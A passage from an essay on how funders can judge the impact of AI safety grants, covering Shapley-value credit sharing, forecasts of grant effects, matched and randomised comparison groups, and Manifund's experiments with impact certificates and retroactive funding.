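| In proportion to money given | $44,000 | $2.96m | $3m |
| By what would have been lost without each funder | $1.8m | $3m | $4.8m |
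| By Shapley value | $0.9m | $2.1m | $3m |

Dividing credit by how much each funder gave leaves the early donor with almost none, even though the project probably wouldn't have existed without them. Crediting each funder with what would have been lost without them solves that problem, but the two funders' credit then adds up to $4.8 million.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. The early donor adds no surplus if they join before the foundation and $1.8 million if they join after it, so their share is the average, $900,000.

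A donor deciding whether to make a grant should ask what would be lost without it. Funders reporting their total impact should divide the credit for each success so that the shares add up to the whole, or they will count the same success more than once.

The early grant is worth 60 times its cost by one of these methods and 30 times by the other, but both figures depend on the 60%. If the project would certainly have started anyway, only a few months later, and the delay would have cost 5% of the surplus, the grant saved $150,000. That is five times its cost, which is still very good. The founder's account of Timaeus sounds closer to this case.

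### Better ways to find out

Before seeing how a project turns out, a funder should estimate the chance that it would have gone ahead without the grant, because the grant can seem essential once the project has succeeded. Recording the estimate along with a forecast of the results makes it harder to redefine success later.

FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) estimates each of 18 AI safety projects' chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. FutureSearch made the estimates with its own AI forecasting tool. A project would count as successful if, by the end of 2028, outsiders had put money or effort into acting on its new work, such as by using its tools in an official test. For AI Safety Camp, a training programme, the estimated chance was 16% with no donation, 20% with $20,000 and 26% with $50,000.

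Full funding raised the chance of success by 14 percentage points on average. For Timaeus, $589,000 raised it by only three points, so an early grant to an organisation can be excellent and a later one much less useful.

In 2029 anyone will be able to check how accurate these forecasts were, though 18 projects is a small sample. The effect of a donation will still be impossible to observe directly, because each project will have received only one amount.

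To measure that effect, a funder needs to compare grantees with similar people who got no grant. The Fore's *Portfolio Performance Compared to Algorithmic Control Group* (2022) attempts this comparison outside AI safety. The Fore gives small British charities and social enterprises up to £30,000. It matched each of 57 charities it had funded with 20 others of similar size, age, region and purpose. In the three years after the grant, the grantees' median income rose by 96%, while that of the matched charities fell by 10%. The Fore's own money accounted for only about 17% of the grantees' income growth.

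But The Fore had chosen from more than 3,000 applications and was looking for exceptional leaders, so its grantees might have grown quickly without its help. The comparison also covered only charities that were still active, so it left out any grantees that had closed.

Applicants just below the bar are a better comparison group. If the bar is 2.9, someone who scored 2.8 is probably very similar to someone who scored 3.0. A fund could ask all its applicants for permission to contact them two years later, then find out what they did and who paid for it. If most of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere, the fund's grants made less difference than it thought.

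Another possible comparison group comes from Astral Codex Ten's 2025 round, in which Alexander turned down many good ideas because he had too little money or a complicated conflict of interest.

A random draw would be more reliable. If 40 proposals are too close to rank and the fund can afford 20, it can choose the 20 by lot and track the results of all 40. The two groups should then differ only by the grants and chance. The peer-review studies suggest that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals anyway, so the fund would lose little by using a lottery.

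Luck remains a problem when the groups are small. Suppose 45% of grantees and 30% of rejected applicants still work on AI safety after two years. A study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If grants double the chance of a very large success from 1% to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect, which is nearly three times the number of grants the Long-Term Future Fund ever made.

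Experiments could show whether small grants help people stay in the field or start sooner, especially if several funds combined their data. They are unlikely to show whether small grants produce more major successes. They would also cover only borderline proposals, while the greatest successes may come from applications a fund accepts without hesitation.

### Paying for results afterwards

With retroactive funding, a funder pays for work after people can see what it is worth. The researcher still needs money in the meantime. One solution is for an investor to buy an impact certificate at the start, which gives the investor a claim on any later payment.

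Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's first website, explains that its later funders were supposed to price a payment for results like an ordinary grant, adjusted for the chance of success. A funder who would have given $30,000 to a project with a 30% chance of success would pay $100,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

An investor who pays $30,000 for the certificate breaks even on average and makes a profit only by choosing better projects than the funder would have. If the investor sees only a 50% chance that the funder will still pay, the certificate is worth $15,000 to them and the project may get nothing.

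Certificates can also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. The investor may earn a large reward if it goes well, but loses only the original investment if it goes badly. Funders can reduce this danger by refusing to reward projects that were reckless at the start, even if they turned out well.

Manifund's founders wanted to create a market in these certificates, inspired by proposals from Paul Christiano and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. They first tested the idea with Alexander, on a round of small forecasting projects rather than AI safety research. *What happened to impact markets* (2026) says the team then had nothing to do for six months while the grantees worked. During that time, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested regranting and found a donor for it, and it became one of Manifund's main activities.

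Manifund still likes the idea of impact markets but admits that its small tests didn't work out. People who are good at investing early have little time, and the sums were too small to justify the extra complication. Others have lost interest. When Manifund proposed a session on impact markets at a 2026 conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, nobody signed up.

Manifund now thinks founders can get many of the same benefits by starting a company. Early funders buy shares, and a larger funder can later pay the company a prize or buy those shares at a higher price. This works best for projects that can sell something. A company can also become valuable without making AI any safer. For the many groups that remain charities, Manifund plans to test impact markets with imaginary money and publish its calculations.

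Simple retroactive grants still happen on a tiny scale. In November 2025, a Manifund regrantor made a grant of about $1,000, labelled retroactive, for a poster presentation at a workshop.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants and Lightcone Commons' direct grants use a similar idea with much more money. However, evaluators usually judge those grants within months, long before the results are clear.
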